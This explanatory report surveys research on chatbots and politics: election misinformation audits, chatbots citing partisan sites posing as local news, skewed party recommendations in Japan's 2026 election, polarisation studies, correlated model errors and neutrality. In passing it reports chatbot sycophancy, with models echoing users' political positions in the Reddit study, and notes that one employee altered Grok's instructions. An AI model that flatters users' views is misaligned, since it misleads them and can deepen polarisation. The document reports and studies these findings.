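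Search engines left the stories unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, although NPR set them an easy test. A page of results passed if just one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, whether or not a user would have clicked on it. The AI summaries above the links failed even more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's did not. Far more Americans see such summaries than ask chatbots about politics, so the least reliable form of AI answer in the test probably has the largest audience. Google objected that the questions were unusual and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

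In a much larger audit, Forum AI had experts judge 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about politics and other news. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90% of the answers about the midterm elections were materially flawed. The flaws included a clear partisan lean and a link to a foreign state-controlled outlet, so an answer could fail without containing a false statement. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

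Even the 36% is compatible with most claims being correct. If an answer makes ten claims and each has a 96% chance of being right, about a third of such answers will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). A reader would usually learn more truth than falsehood from such an answer, but a mistake about the voter registration deadline could keep someone from voting. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* concludes that chatbots now avoid some of earlier models' obvious errors but still give voters less complete information than state and local sources do.

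A chatbot that searches the web also depends on what others have published. In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often on subjects where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's own test, Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded.

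### Partisan sites that pose as local news

Campaigns can exploit the shortage of reliable sources on local races by publishing sites that look like local newspapers. In September 2026 NewsGuard released an audit of how seven chatbots handled election questions involving 12 such sites, six on each side. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that the chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 81 of 168 answers (48.2%). Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan, and in 13 answers a partisan site was the only source named in the text. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers, and Grok least often, in 7 of 24.

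It is hard to tell from the sites' names who is behind them. The Alaska Navigator covers Alaska's Senate race, and a local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, traced it to One Nation, a Republican-aligned group. A voter who saw the name in a chatbot's answer would probably take it for an ordinary news site.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard notes that the progressive networks published much more often in the period it examined, which could explain the gap even if the chatbots had no preference for the left. The two percentages add up to 48.2%, which means that no answer cited sites from both sides. Some readers may therefore have received one campaign's selection of facts without the other's reply.

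NewsGuard chose its questions with these sites in mind, so the 48.2% is not an estimate of the share of all election answers that rely on them. It also counted citations and did not measure whether the answers were false or changed anyone's vote. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

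NPR, which sells no such product, found something similar a month later. It asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the Beacon or a related site in 19 answers, about half of those in the test. NPR could not find out who runs the sites. Huo's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so chatbot companies can evidently do something about the problem.

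A political group can therefore influence chatbots' answers without having its own chatbot. Publishing on the open web is cheaper and can reach people who would never install a partisan chatbot. Since Republicans and Democrats both use ChatGPT, a site like the Beacon could mislead people in both parties through it.

### Japan's 2026 election

Several companies' models gave the same questionable advice about Japan's general election of 8 February 2026. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which of eleven parties an invented voter should support. They sent 36,300 requests in the week before the vote, varying the voter's gender and region and, in most cases, adding an opinion on one of 12 issues.

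When the voter stated no opinion, the models showed no consistent lean to the left. Three of the five often recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party, and none recommended the Communist Party more than 7.3% of the time. But when the voter opposed changing Japan's pacifist constitution, the probability of a Communist recommendation rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Voters with left-wing views on defence spending, nuclear power and several other issues got similar advice. Two other parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, take equally left-wing positions on the constitution and nuclear power, yet the models recommended them much less often. Four more powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern when tested after the election.

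Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the sources the models could reach. The Communist Party's website, which includes its newspaper Akahata, is fully open to AI systems, while major Japanese news outlets try to block them. Party websites were the main type of source in 42.2% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, and national newspapers in 12.9%. The models also often classified party pages as independent journalism. This is partly understandable for Akahata, which publishes news articles and signed editorials in the style of a commercial newspaper.

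The explanation fits GPT-5 Mini better than Grok. Grok cited mostly national newspapers, especially the business daily Nikkei, so the blocks evidently did not stop it from using them. Its recommendations were also more sensitive to the question about the constitution than those of any other model in the main test. Giving Grok access to posts on X as well changed each party's share of its recommendations by less than two percentage points. If different sources change the advice so little, something else must contribute to the Communists' advantage. The models may have learned in training to associate the party with these causes.

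The design of the question probably exaggerated the effect too, because each model had to name a single party on the basis of one opinion. If a model's sources made the Communists look like a slightly better match than Reiwa for someone who wants to keep the constitution, the model could name the Communists almost every time, although a human adviser might mention both. A voter who described several opinions, or asked for a comparison of the parties, might have got much more varied answers.

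The test used invented voters, so it cannot show whether real people would follow the advice. Miyazaki and Hall cite a 2025 study by Velez, Green and Sevi that found, according to its title, that chatbots built to give voting advice "inform but seldom sway young unaligned voters". But someone who ignores a recommendation may still be misled about which parties share their views.

A left-leaning voter who checked one company's chatbot against another's would often have received the same recommendation from both, and might have taken the agreement as confirmation. Chatbots that rely on the same open websites may make the same mistakes.

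Chatbots' access to sources could become more uneven. In 2025 Japan's newspaper association called on AI companies to respect the technical blocks on its members' sites. Newspapers have good reason to protect reporting they pay to produce. But if every AI company complied, chatbots would have to rely more on party websites and social media, whose owners want chatbots to read as much as possible.

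## Do chatbots moderate opinions and reduce hostility?

Chatbots can reduce hostility between parties for a short time, at least when researchers arrange the conversation. In experiments, Americans felt warmer towards the other party after talking with a bot that represented it, but most of the effect disappeared within a week or a month. It is less clear whether everyday chatbot use moderates opinions, because the best-known evidence comes from a simulation. In a study of real Reddit discussions, political comments seemed to move further apart after ChatGPT's launch, even as they became more polite.

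### The argument that chatbots reverse social media

In January 2026 an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good as she drove her car in Minneapolis. Elon Musk wrote on X that she had tried to run people over. When users asked Musk's chatbot, Grok, about the evidence, it answered that she had not. In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews notes that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers, and thinks this is because companies train their models on very similar text.

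Matthews divides communication technologies into those that make people's views of reality diverge and those that make them converge. The printing press made them diverge by spreading Protestant ideas and by letting scholars compare texts that no medieval monk could have read side by side, which made contradictions easier to see. Social media is his modern example of the same effect. American network television made views converge. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time showed one of three evening newscasts. Matthews expects chatbots to work more like television, because they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user gives them some context.

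In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams says he thinks social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that language models will move some of it back. One of his reasons is commercial, according to the columnist Chris Roper in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* AI companies hope to make large profits by selling expert-level intelligence, so partisan or false answers damage the product and create legal risks. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) explains that social media companies earn money from attention and lose nothing when a conspiracy theory attracts more of it than a lecture does, whereas a law firm will not pay for a model that misstates case law.

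Williams's other main reason is that chatbots are patient and polite. People who admit a mistake to an expert in public may feel they have lost status, especially if the expert is condescending. In a private conversation with a chatbot, they can ask as many questions as they like and change their minds without anyone noticing.

The commercial argument applies best to large companies that sell one model to both businesses and the public. Gab does not need law firms as customers, so it has less to lose if Arya endorses a conspiracy theory. Vox also points out that a company that does badly in the business market might flatter ordinary users to keep them. Economic theories of reputation suggest that a company can also protect its reputation for accuracy while leaving out one side's arguments.

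Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says that his own use of language models convinced him more than anything else, Hvylya reports. Matthews's main doubt is about sycophancy. He suspects that it becomes serious only for a minority of people after very long conversations, and that companies will reduce it to avoid paying large sums to people it has harmed. The audit of 160 real ChatGPT accounts partly supports him, since memory moved the answers only slightly towards each user's side. But companies may personalise chatbots much more. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* describes assistants that would learn a person's tastes, knowledge and values and repackage the internet to match, and predicts that they would fracture shared understanding even more.

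Chatbots may also have less polarisation to reverse than the argument assumes. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the British blog From Arse to Elbow, points out that polarisation between Democrats and Republicans began to increase in the 1970s, long before social media. People who start using a chatbot also do not necessarily leave X or Facebook. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, that most people will still consume little political news, and that public opinion will still be hard to change for long.

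### The Financial Times simulation

John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea for the Financial Times in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026). He started with tens of thousands of survey responses about policies and political beliefs. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies their source as the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. He then had language models posing as users discuss political subjects with the most widely used chatbots.

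All the chatbots drew users away from the most extreme positions. On average, Grok drew them towards the centre-right, while the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models drew them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Burn-Murdoch reports that this held when the chatbots knew a user's politics, and after he accounted for which party's supporters use which chatbot. The chatbots almost never agreed that elections were rigged or that vaccines cause autism. In his earlier analysis, people who post on social media were more likely than the general population to believe these claims.

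In UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch objects that nobody has shown that simulated users respond to arguments as people do. He also criticises the way Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new position. It was a weighted average:

new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

This formula by itself makes convergence very likely. Suppose a progressive is at −0.8 on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), a conservative is at +0.8, and a chatbot gives both of them an answer at −0.2. The progressive moves to −0.68 and the conservative to +0.60, so the distance between them shrinks by 20%, from 1.6 to 1.28. It would shrink by the same amount if the chatbot gave both of them far-right answers at +1. Even a chatbot that partly agreed with each user would bring them closer together. The distance could grow only if the chatbot's answers to the two users were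 further apart than the users themselves were.

The simulation found that chatbots' answers are less extreme than the opinions of committed partisans, which fits the tests in which mainstream chatbots gave similar and fairly moderate answers. But it does not show that people would move towards those answers. A strong supporter of tariffs who hears a mild argument for them might become more certain, whereas the simulation's formula always makes that person more moderate.

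The 20% is probably too high as well. Rosen-Birch says Burn-Murdoch based it on a British study of persuasion, but the models in that study had instructions to persuade people. Aldahoul and colleagues found no detectable effect on opinions when Americans talked with models that merely leaned one way.

The formula also shows what would happen if conservatives used a chatbot at +0.3 and progressives used one at −0.3. The two committed partisans would still move towards the middle, from +0.8 to +0.70 and from −0.8 to −0.70. But a moderate conservative at +0.1 would move out to +0.14, and a moderate progressive at −0.1 would move out to −0.14. Two slanted chatbots could therefore bring committed partisans closer together while moving moderates further apart. A single chatbot at 0 would bring both pairs closer together.

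The blog From Arse to Elbow raises a different problem, following an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky. The survey questions seem to have emphasised differences between Democrats and Republicans, and the position furthest to the left was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, many of the simulation's "extreme" progressives were ordinary Democrats. The blog also notes that the users still formed two camps after talking with the chatbots, only slightly closer together.

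### Is a move towards expert opinion broadening?

Moving towards expert opinion can make people better informed but their views less varied. Suppose ten people each know a different argument about rent control. If they all ask the same chatbot and remember only the three arguments it gives them, each person knows more, but the group now knows three arguments instead of ten.

The American television networks converged on what Matthews calls an "inherently limited and slanted consensus". In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, civil rights activists who had gone to Alabama. A few years later Smith could say the same things on air without trouble, because the mood of the country had changed. Matthews includes this example even though it counts against his own argument. Vox adds that the same media environment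 helped the American government to wage a war "in the name of lies".

Williams accepts that experts are sometimes wrong and that a loss of diversity in people's beliefs could be dangerous. From Arse to Elbow is much more hostile to the idea. The blogger thinks centrists like chatbots because chatbots push aside opinions from outside the centre, some of which will turn out to be right. An authoritarian government could also make the main chatbots support its version of events, in which case convergence would spread propaganda. Roper worries that a handful of AI companies would take over the gatekeeping that newspapers and broadcasters once did, with less interest in holding the powerful to account.

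Moderate opinion and expert opinion can be far apart, and much of this disagreement comes from treating them as the same thing, as the Financial Times article tends to do. Newspapers and broadcasters gave time to climate sceptics for the sake of balance, and a person who settled halfway between the two sides would have ended up some way from the scientists' view. On the death penalty, experts have no special authority over the choice between mercy and retribution. A chatbot that moves people towards the evidence on whether executions deter murder makes them better informed. If it also moves them towards a middle position on retribution, it narrows the range of opinion without making anyone more accurate.

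Individual experts may also lose influence even if expert knowledge becomes more influential. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, expects AI to weaken the market power of experts. His example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for Covid-19 and often implied that his scientific status was enough to dismiss doubts. People who can ask a chatbot what other researchers found have less need to rely on Raoult's word. This would broaden public opinion, provided that the chatbot reports dissent among experts as well as the majority view.

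### Reddit after the launch of ChatGPT

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. It compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier to allow for seasonal changes.

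They scored each comment's vocabulary from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), much as Bisbee and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations, using political phrases from 2021 speeches in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "gas prices" for Republicans. After the launch, commenters who had leaned liberal or conservative wrote comments that leaned further in the same direction. The change was large enough to move the median commenter on each side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Commenters near the centre moved slightly to the left.

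Wang and colleagues attribute the growing distance to sycophancy. Comments that a detector flagged as likely to involve AI tended to echo the political position of the post they answered. This reinforced shared views when the commenter and poster were on the same side, and softened disagreement when they were on opposite sides. The reinforcing effect was much stronger, so the overall distance grew. The growth was concentrated among people who commented less often. Their comments also became longer and more predictable after the launch, as AI-written text tends to be.

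The timing of the measurements could have produced some of this growth even if ChatGPT had no effect. The researchers classified commenters by what they wrote between June and November 2021, which overlapped with the comparison year that began in September 2021. Someone who usually writes neutral comments but complained about "gas prices" twice that autumn would count as conservative, and would probably return to neutral comments in the winter. The comparison year would therefore show commenters drifting back towards the middle after November. The later year would show much less drift, because by then the classification was at least nine months old. Subtracting the comparison year's change from the later year's would make it look as if ChatGPT had pushed commenters away from the middle. The problem would be worst for people who comment rarely, because one or two comments can determine their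 classification, and the study found the growth among these same people.

Wang and colleagues ran several tests that count against two other explanations, the 2022 midterm elections and wider trends on Reddit. Classifying authors using only the comments they posted before September 2021 would show whether the overlap matters.

The AI detector is another weak point. On average it gave comments only a 28.6% probability of being human, although ChatGPT did not exist during three of the four periods in the sample. The researchers counted the 30% of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted, which must have included many that people wrote themselves. They expect such errors to average out over millions of comments. That is plausible if the errors are random, but not if the detector tends to flag certain kinds of human comment, such as long, formal ones that repeat the post's vocabulary.

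The finding about tone does not depend on how the researchers classified commenters' politics. Average toxicity, as scored by a model trained on people's ratings of rude or threatening comments, fell by as much as the gap between a median comment and one at about the 20th percentile. The language also moved further from words associated with hate. Both changes appeared in exchanges within and between parties, and even in comments that the detector classified as human-written. Wang and colleagues think polite AI-assisted comments changed how everyone else wrote, but something unrelated to AI may have made the whole forum calmer.

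Politer language is also only indirect evidence about affective polarisation. A person can use ChatGPT to turn an insult into a courteous paragraph and still despise the reader, so researchers have to ask people how they feel.

### Talking with a bot that stands for the other party

Benjamin Lira Luttges and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,960 Americans for *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. They told a chatbot to answer as a typical member of the opposing party, but didn't script its positions, and told participants to find out what that party thinks.

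In one experiment, 500 people talked with such a bot for ten minutes about environmental policy. Beforehand, the Democrats thought the average Republican opposed buying environmentally friendly products, but the average Republican moderately supported doing so. Republicans were much more accurate about Democrats. After the conversation, both groups estimated the other side's views more accurately, and their warmth towards it rose by an average of 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment had no comparison group, so some people may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

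The next experiment did have comparison groups. Democrats who talked with a Republican bot rated Republicans at 29.2 out of 100, compared with 17.0 for those who debated with a chatbot about cats and dogs and 17.1 for those who played Space Invaders. The researchers excluded people who switched browser tabs too often or finished too quickly, which left 198 people in the first group, compared with 244 and 237 in the others. Those who remained in the Republican bot group may therefore have been more patient or open-minded. But in a later experiment with 1,104 Democrats, which also measured their feelings beforehand, the effect was 9.75 points after only five minutes. A week later, it was about 1 point, which could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined the follow-ups from both experiments, they found a small lasting effect, mainly among the more extreme partisans.

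The bots seem to have worked by correcting mistaken beliefs. When a language model scored all the conversations, the biggest difference was that the political bots contradicted stereotypes of the other party more often than the cats-and-dogs bot did. In the experiment with Space Invaders, the political bots were no friendlier than the cats-and-dogs bot. People whose beliefs about the other party became more accurate also tended to feel warmer towards it.

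The bots were not especially accurate. On a five-point scale of environmental attitudes, the Republican bot scored 3.1, while real Republicans averaged 3.7. Democrats could still learn from it because their own estimates were even further off. A bot that exaggerated more than its users did would probably have the opposite effect. A Democrat who tried Arya to learn how Republicans think might come away with a worse and less accurate opinion of them.

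### When the bot defies expectations

If people warm to the other party because it surprises them, the size of the effect should depend on what the chatbot says. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans. Each participant chose an issue and wrote an opinion about it. A chatbot then presented itself as a member of either the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the opinion over up to four exchanges.

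The table compares three of the combinations with the most predictable one, a bot that came from the person's own party and agreed with them. The first column of numbers shows the change in affective polarisation, measured as warmth towards one's own party minus warmth towards the other. Affective polarisation averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. The second column shows the change in how far apart people thought the parties were on the issue, a gap that averaged 49.5 points beforehand.

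| Bot | Gap in warmth | Perceived distance between the parties | Main reason for the change in warmth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | −4.6 | Cooler feelings towards own party |
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | −9.6 | Warmer feelings towards the other party |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | No reliable change | Warmer feelings towards the other party |

The other party's bot had the largest effect on hostility when it agreed with the participant, and this was the only effect that was reliable among both Republicans and Democrats. Its effect when it disagreed is doubtful, because that effect disappeared when the researchers counted only the 1,456 people who had correctly understood the bot's position. None of the conversations made people's opinions noticeably more moderate or more extreme. Hostility and disagreement can therefore change separately, as they also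 seemed to do on Reddit.

A smaller gap in warmth does not always mean less hostility. People who met a member of their own party who disagreed with them mostly came to like their own side less, which does little to reduce hostility toward the other side. The agreeable bot from the other party may have misled people. It took the participant's position regardless of what that party's supporters thought, so a Democrat could end up believing that Republicans were closer to their own view on abortion than they are. In the environmental experiments, by contrast, people became warmer as their beliefs became more accurate.

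Kim and colleagues contacted people again at least four weeks later, and almost all the effects had disappeared among the 1,627 who answered. The exception was that people who had talked with a bot from their own party that disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their position on the issue. The researchers suspect that lasting change would need repeated conversations, which neither study tested.

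### Who would start such a conversation?

Repeated conversations would require willing participants. To measure how much partisans dislike talking with the other side, Lira Luttges and colleagues offered 608 people a choice between three minutes of conversation about immigration and time spent reflecting on their own death. People were still reluctant to talk when the partner was an AI, but only roughly half as reluctant as when the partner was a real opponent. On average, they found the conversation as unpleasant as 5.06 minutes of reflection with an AI and 9.65 minutes with a real opponent.

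One conversation with a bot may also make people slightly more willing to talk with a member of the other party. In another of the experiments, 1,069 people talked for five minutes with either the other party's bot or the cats-and-dogs bot. They then chose between talking with a real member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on death for three minutes. Of those who had talked with the political bot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others.

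Outside an experiment, people can choose a chatbot they find more agreeable. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues were most satisfied with the bot that shared both their party and their opinion, and least satisfied with the one from their own party that disagreed with them. Kim and colleagues doubt that partisans with entrenched beliefs would seek out a bot that challenged them.

Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest putting short conversations with the other party's bot into news apps or social media, where people would come across them without looking for them. Readers could still ignore them.

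## Is one neutral chatbot better than many slanted ones, or one that shows several views?

Which is better depends mostly on whether people compare different chatbots' answers. Those who do can end up better informed than the users of any single chatbot. Those who rely on one slanted chatbot gain nothing from the others, and they have less in common with people who chose differently. A neutral chatbot that everyone used would preserve common ground, but its mistakes would reach everyone and its owner would have enormous influence. A chatbot that shows several views in each answer could spare people the effort of comparing. In experiments, people on both sides approve of such answers, but nobody has tested whether months of ordinary use would leave the public better informed.

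### When chatbots lean: an illustration

Suppose one chatbot moves its users 5 points to the left on a 100-point scale, and another moves its users 5 points to the right. If 60% of each party uses its own side's chatbot and 40% uses the other side's, each party's average moves 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point towards its own side, so the gap between the parties grows by 2 points.

| Who uses what | Change in the gap between the parties | Change in the public's average position |
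| --- | --- | --- |
| Both parties use both chatbots equally | 0 | 0 |
| Each party splits 60–40 towards its own side's chatbot | +2 points | 0 |
| Each party uses only its own side's chatbot | +10 points | 0 |
| Everyone uses one chatbot with the same slant | 0 | 5 points in one direction |

The 60–40 split is realistic, since it matches the larger partisan gap in the experiment where Americans chose among four chatbots. The 5-point shift is a high estimate, because chatbots have moved people that far only when instructed to persuade them.

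Studies of polarisation would miss the effect of a shared slant, because it moves both parties together. A 5-point shift of the whole public could easily decide an election. A perfectly neutral shared chatbot would avoid both kinds of change. But if its owner's idea of neutrality is 5 points off, public opinion shifts as in the last row of the table, and people have no chatbot with a different slant to help them notice.

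### When chatbots make mistakes: an illustration

Suppose three chatbots answer yes-or-no questions of fact. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Someone who asks all three and follows the majority will be right 89.6% of the time, because all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

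Two people who use different chatbots are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on only 68%. Two people who use the same chatbot always agree, but they are both wrong on 20% of questions.

Variety therefore makes people who ask only one chatbot agree less, without making them more accurate. When they disagree, they at least learn that somebody must be wrong, a warning that users of a shared chatbot don't get. But two people who both ask all three chatbots do better. They always agree, and they are both wrong only 10.4% of the time.

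The three chatbots give the same answer to 52% of the questions, and that answer is right 98.5% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time, which is no better than asking one chatbot. People who compare the three answers therefore learn which ones they need to check elsewhere.

### Mill, Condorcet and the value of comparing

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for hearing opponents. He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain a part of the truth that the popular one lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it hold their own opinion as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Mill wrote that someone who "knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". He also thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, since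 others tend to present them weakly.

Mill's argument supports a variety of chatbots only for people who use more than one. A conservative who uses only a conservative chatbot does not understand liberals any better just because liberal chatbots exist.

In his jury theorem of 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave a different reason for consulting several sources. When a group votes on a question with a right answer, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided each member is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent. With nine chatbots instead of three, the majority in the illustration would be right 98% of the time.

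The theorem does not apply to values. If seven of nine chatbots favour abolishing the death penalty, that is no evidence that abolition is right. Mill's argument still applies, because a person can learn from the reasons on each side without counting votes.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that asking more chatbots has a drawback, because users see more disagreement. They count a panel as split if at least two advisers take each side. With 20 independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but users see a split on about 61% of questions. If each adviser is right only 70% of the time, splits become more common than correct majorities once there are 14 advisers.

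Some people might conclude from these splits that nobody knows the answer, though Sasahara and colleagues have not tested how people react. A little caution would be reasonable after a close vote. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

### Real chatbots share many of their mistakes

Real chatbots fail the independence condition. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. If the models' mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the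 time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their mistakes, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together. The average was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of the "mistakes" may have been defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since people also disagreed about many of the pairs.

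Tests with clearer right answers give similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outnumbered the correct ones. This problem may be worse among more accurate models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models and found that the mistakes of the more accurate ones overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

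Shared mistakes make variety less useful, but also less divisive. To add Kohli's correlation to the illustration, suppose that on 39% of questions the three chatbots all repeat one source that is right 80% of the time, and that they err independently on the rest. The majority is then right about 86% of the time instead of 89.6%, and two people who use different chatbots agree on about 80% of questions instead of 68%.

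None of these tests covered political news. Chatbots with different approved outlets might make more varied mistakes on that subject, although the test on Japan's election also found shared faults.

### Accuracy, common ground, choice and power

| | One neutral chatbot | Many slanted chatbots | One chatbot that shows several views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Everyone gets the same mistakes | Better for people who compare, but not for others | Conflicting answers can expose mistakes, unless every voice repeats them |
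| Common ground | Large | Small if people sort and do not compare | Large, because opponents read the same arguments |
| Freedom of choice | Small | Large, if users know how each chatbot leans | Users weigh the arguments, but someone else selects them |
| Concentration of power | High | Lower, though each owner can influence its own users | High, unless outsiders write the different views |

The first and last columns depend on people accepting a single provider and on that provider remaining trustworthy. Acceptance is doubtful, because even a fact-check is less effective with one party's supporters when it comes from Grok. When a single xAI employee altered Grok's instructions, people could switch to another chatbot, which they could not do if there were only one.

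A single chatbot may also serve minorities badly without any political intent. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi explain that training a statistical model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations. Small groups, and groups that rarely appear in the training text, are more likely to ask questions the model handles badly, and its answers may give no sign of this. A specialised product such as the Islamic assistant Ansari might serve its users better than a neutral chatbot for everyone.

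### How close can a chatbot get to neutrality?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that complete neutrality is impossible. A position halfway between left and right is still a position, and declining to take sides favours whichever side is already stronger. Even committing to neutrality means endorsing particular values, such as tolerance. Training can also slant a model, and its answers vary at random, so even a model that is balanced on average can give a particular user a lopsided answer.

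Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think companies should try to get close to neutrality. A chatbot can refuse to answer, offer related facts without taking a position, present all reasonable views or label its answer as biased. Each method has drawbacks. Refusing is easy to understand and treats both sides alike, but it can keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that people would accept a nearly neutral chatbot. It defines neutrality by how people on opposite sides of an issue judge an answer. Its method first discards any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. It then picks the remaining answer with the most equal approval from both sides. The first step prevents the method from choosing a useless refusal just because both sides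 dislike it equally.

The researchers took 200 questions, some of them angry or loaded, from Reddit posts on 20 disputed issues and generated eight answers to each question. Each of 7,434 Americans then gave their position on four of the issues and rated one anonymous answer on each. The balanced answers had one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval).

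| Type of answer | Approval on the more conservative side | Approval on the more liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written from the conservative side's perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written from the liberal side's perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side's approval was less than a tenth lower for a balanced answer than for an answer from its own perspective. Grok's ordinary answers were almost equally acceptable to both sides, but both liked the balanced ones more. An audit that measured only the difference in approval between the sides would have rated the two kinds of answer about the same.

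Balance reduced approval much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. Some people objected to hearing from the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

Stray and colleagues think balanced chatbots could attract partisans because the average loss was small. That is plausible for a general-purpose product, but participants never had to choose between a balanced chatbot and one that always agreed with them. Even a small preference might add up over hundreds of conversations, and people who care most about abortion might leave first.

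The more basic objection is that approval does not measure truth. If half the public believes something false, an answer that treats the question as open may win more equal approval from the two sides than a correct one. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. They suggest that opponents would punish false claims, which would encourage accuracy, but they have not tested this.

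### Who decides which views are reasonable?

A balanced two-paragraph answer can still leave out most of what people think. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans to write their views on value-laden questions and vote on one another's statements. They used the votes to group people by viewpoint. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people who held it felt, on average, that a model's answer mostly represented them.

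Each of the eight models covered only 35% to 41% of the viewpoints on average. Taking the best of all eight answers for each viewpoint raised the figure to 69%. This supports consulting several chatbots, even ones without a deliberate slant, although few people would read eight answers to one question.

Models that seemed more neutral to readers in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study tended to cover fewer viewpoints. The comparison included only seven models, so the pattern could be due to chance, but a plausible explanation is that bland, middle-of-the-road answers offend few people while also representing few people's views.

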